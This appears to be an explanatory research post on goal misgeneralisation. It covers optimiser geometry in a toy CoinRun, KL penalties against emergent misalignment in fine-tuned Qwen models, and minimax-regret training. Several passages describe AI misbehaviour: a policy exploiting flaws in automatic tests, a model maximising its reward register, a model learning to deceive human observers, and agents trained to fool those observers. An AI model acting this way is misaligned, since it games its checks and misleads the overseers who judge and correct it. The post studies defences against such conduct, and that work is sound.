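Ruthenis suggests that an algorithm that took the shortest path to a solution instead of the steepest one would more or less fix the problem, but calls this a pipe dream. The miniature CoinRun gives a reason to doubt that such an algorithm would help. There, gradient descent from zero moves in a straight line to the nearest perfect fit, so its path is both the steepest and the shortest in Euclidean distance. The resulting agent still goes to the end of the level.

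Erik Jenner made a related objection to Ruthenis's proposal in the post to train a model first only to predict the world, with as few built-in behaviours as possible, and then to follow human instructions. Jenner replied that many objectives would be simple to express in terms of such a model and would earn high reward. For example, the model might follow commands literally or try to maximise the number in its reward register. Removing the early proxies doesn't ensure that the model learns the intended goal instead of one of these.

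Charlie Steiner argued that a less greedy optimiser could make matters worse. Developers can collect examples of AI behaviour that human observers approve of, but not examples of an AI doing what people truly want. A model that learns the distribution of these approved examples very accurately learns to act in ways that deceive the observers. Some alignment schemes therefore depend on limited data and on a bias towards interpretations that humans prefer, and that bias may come partly from SGD.

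Jobst Heitzig proposed "stochastic cone descent", an optimiser designed to stay near its starting point. It would choose the direction that leads least far from the start, among those within a fixed angle of the steepest one. Ruthenis answered that this was a change comparable to momentum or Adam and wouldn't robustly remove the optimiser's greediness. Heitzig correctly objected that neither of those methods uses the distance from the starting point. But in the miniature CoinRun, the solution nearest the start is the proxy, so favouring nearby solutions wouldn't help.

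Ruthenis's answer is too strong if it means that changing the optimiser has no meaningful effect, because the digit-and-pixel networks behaved differently after training with SGD than with Muon. The results better fit the weaker claim that no standard optimiser reliably avoids proxies of all strengths.

### Staying close to a flawed model

A KL penalty measures how far a model's outputs have moved from the starting model's, so it can be applied without knowing which weights represent which cue. Whether it is good to stay close to the starting model depends on that model.

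The three answers have starting probabilities $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and only the last two earn the reward. Suppose the second passes the automatic tests by exploiting a flaw in them, and the third solves the problem. The KL-nearest policy that always earns the reward keeps the ratio between the starting probabilities of these two answers. That policy is $(0, 0.75, 0.25)$, so it exploits the flaw three times out of four. If the two starting probabilities were reversed, the nearest policy would exploit the flaw only one time in four.

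*InfAlign* (2024) argues that, for policies that form an exponential family, a KL penalty amounts to training on the new reward and the earlier supervised fine-tuning task at the same time. The penalty therefore pulls the model towards whatever it learned from the fine-tuning data, including any mistakes in that data.

### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment suits a KL penalty better, because the starting model usually behaves well and the fine-tuning data are the problem. Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. For the KL defence, they trained on the loss

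$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\theta_0$ is the original model, which they presume to be aligned. They computed the divergence on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so the defence needed no extra data. Because they trained with LoRA, they could get the original model's predictions by switching off the learned correction.

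They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They then asked it general questions, and an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers for alignment and coherence. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers with no defence and with a KL penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$:

| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL | Trained domain, no penalty | Trained domain, KL |
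|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty reduced broad misalignment by 90–92%, even though it measured divergence only on the narrow training data. Each score comes from a single run, and another table in the paper gives 3.0% instead of 2.2% for the legal model at the same setting, so small differences may be noise.

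Results with weaker penalties suggest that the penalty did more than slow all learning, although it also made the model learn less of the narrow behaviour it was trained on. With $\lambda = 0.03$, broad misalignment fell by 87% after training on code and by 48% after training on medical advice, while the narrow behaviour hardly changed. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the model trained on medical advice gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it had also learned very little from its training data.

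The choice of distance mattered too. Kaczér and colleagues found that a penalty on the squared Euclidean distance between the two models' internal activations had almost no effect on misalignment. They only tried weights from 0.01 to 1, which gave similar results, so a much stronger penalty might still have worked.

### What the penalty costs on harmless tasks

A KL penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues made an arithmetic task called OpSwap that changes the meaning of the operators. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30–38% of the problems in the three versions with changed operators. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1%, the same as before training.

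A simplified calculation shows how a modest penalty could do this. Suppose the original model gives the required token a probability of one in a million. If the penalty is reverse KL with $\lambda = 0.1$, the best trained model gives that token a probability of only 69%. An answer that needs ten such tokens would then be right about 2% of the time. With forward KL, these figures are 91% and 39%. Kaczér and colleagues' formula doesn't specify the direction of the KL, so it isn't clear which case applies to their experiment.

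The penalty reduced performance much less on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language that rarely appears in fine-tuning data, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model started at 66.3% and reached 90.7% with no penalty and 87.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1. Training with a weight of 1 lowered its score to 61.3%.

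Changing the data gave a better balance on the 7-billion-parameter model. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% more training examples, choosing ordinary helpful answers to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour and the changed operators. But it gave incoherent answers more often than with the KL penalty. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty reduced misalignment more on three of the four datasets, until they raised the share of added data.

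### When training continues

The KL defence worked at both model sizes, reducing broad misalignment by 86–100% in the larger model. But Kaczér and colleagues describe it as fragile, citing Soligo and colleagues' finding that broad misalignment returned after a very small amount of further training without the penalty.

A defence can also weaken while it is still in use. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalises changes in selected internal features linked to misalignment. The penalty worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment eventually returned when training continued with the penalty still in place. It isn't a KL penalty, which might behave differently.

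The miniature CoinRun shows one way later training can undo a selection. The special metric gave the weights $(0.8, 0.1)$, which favour the coin. Suppose developers then switch to ordinary gradient descent and raise the target score from 1 to 2, with the coin back at the end of the level. Training adds $(0.2, 0.4)$ to the weights and gives $(1.0, 0.5)$, which scores the coin and the end of the level equally. Raising the target again, to 3, makes the agent prefer the end.

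Later training can also undo the effect of better data. A model that learned from better data to rely only on the coin would start at $(1, 0)$ and reach $(1.4, 0.8)$ after the same later training, so it would also prefer the end. Developers would need to keep the useful examples, or the useful metric, in every later stage.

Scale can also cancel the effect of a chosen potential, as Liang and Montúfar proved for certain very wide networks.

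Uncertainty about emergent misalignment itself also limits the evidence on how long these defences last. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after very few good examples, but differences in the length of the training answers largely explained this. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work showing that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of their results with GPT-4o and found that the absolute scores could shift, but the ranking of the defences stayed the same.

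### Minimax regret as an alternative

Instead of relying on geometry to choose between goals that fit the training data, developers can look for situations that tell the goals apart. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this by changing the training objective. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average return over a fixed set of levels. Their alternative minimises the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return in a level:

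$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. An adversary chooses the levels in which the current policy has the most regret, and the policy then trains on them. If an agent ignores the coin, the adversary can choose levels with the coin somewhere else.

A level is distinguishing if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose some of the true reward. The paper's first theorem shows that standard training can permit goal misgeneralisation when these levels are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 in average training return, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could stop at this policy. If pursuing the proxy loses 0.9 in every level after deployment,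 the policy's average return will be that far below the best possible. The theorem establishes only that training could produce such a policy, since it doesn't model which policies the algorithm favours.

By the second theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mix of the available levels. The reason is simple when the agent can see which level it is in, because some policy is then optimal in every level and the lowest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including after deployment. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the shortfall of 0.9 is impossible. The guarantee holds for any optimiser geometry, but only if training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

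Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid-worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the proxy goal is to collect more keys than it needs.

With standard training, agents misgeneralised in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. With all the regret-based methods, agents learned the intended goal in the corner task when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some methods needed fewer. The most advanced method, which made new levels by editing existing ones and calculated the best possible return exactly, was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

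That exact calculation is rarely possible outside simple environments. A more practical version estimates the best possible return from the highest return the agent has achieved so far in the level. In the key task, this estimate was often too low because agents seldom found a good strategy by chance in the distinguishing levels. Training that combined this estimate with level editing did worse than standard training.

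Choosing the levels with the highest regret also works better than choosing those with the lowest return. An adversary that minimises return could keep picking levels in which no policy can score well, and the agent would learn nothing about its goal from them. Regret is low in those levels because even the best policy does badly.

The method still requires training to include levels where the goals favour different behaviour. When the training set had none, regret-based training could succeed only if the adversary's edits could create some. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in these levels. If the reward came from observers who could be fooled, as in Steiner's objection, the adversary would measure regret against the wrong goal and could train the agent to fool them more effectively.
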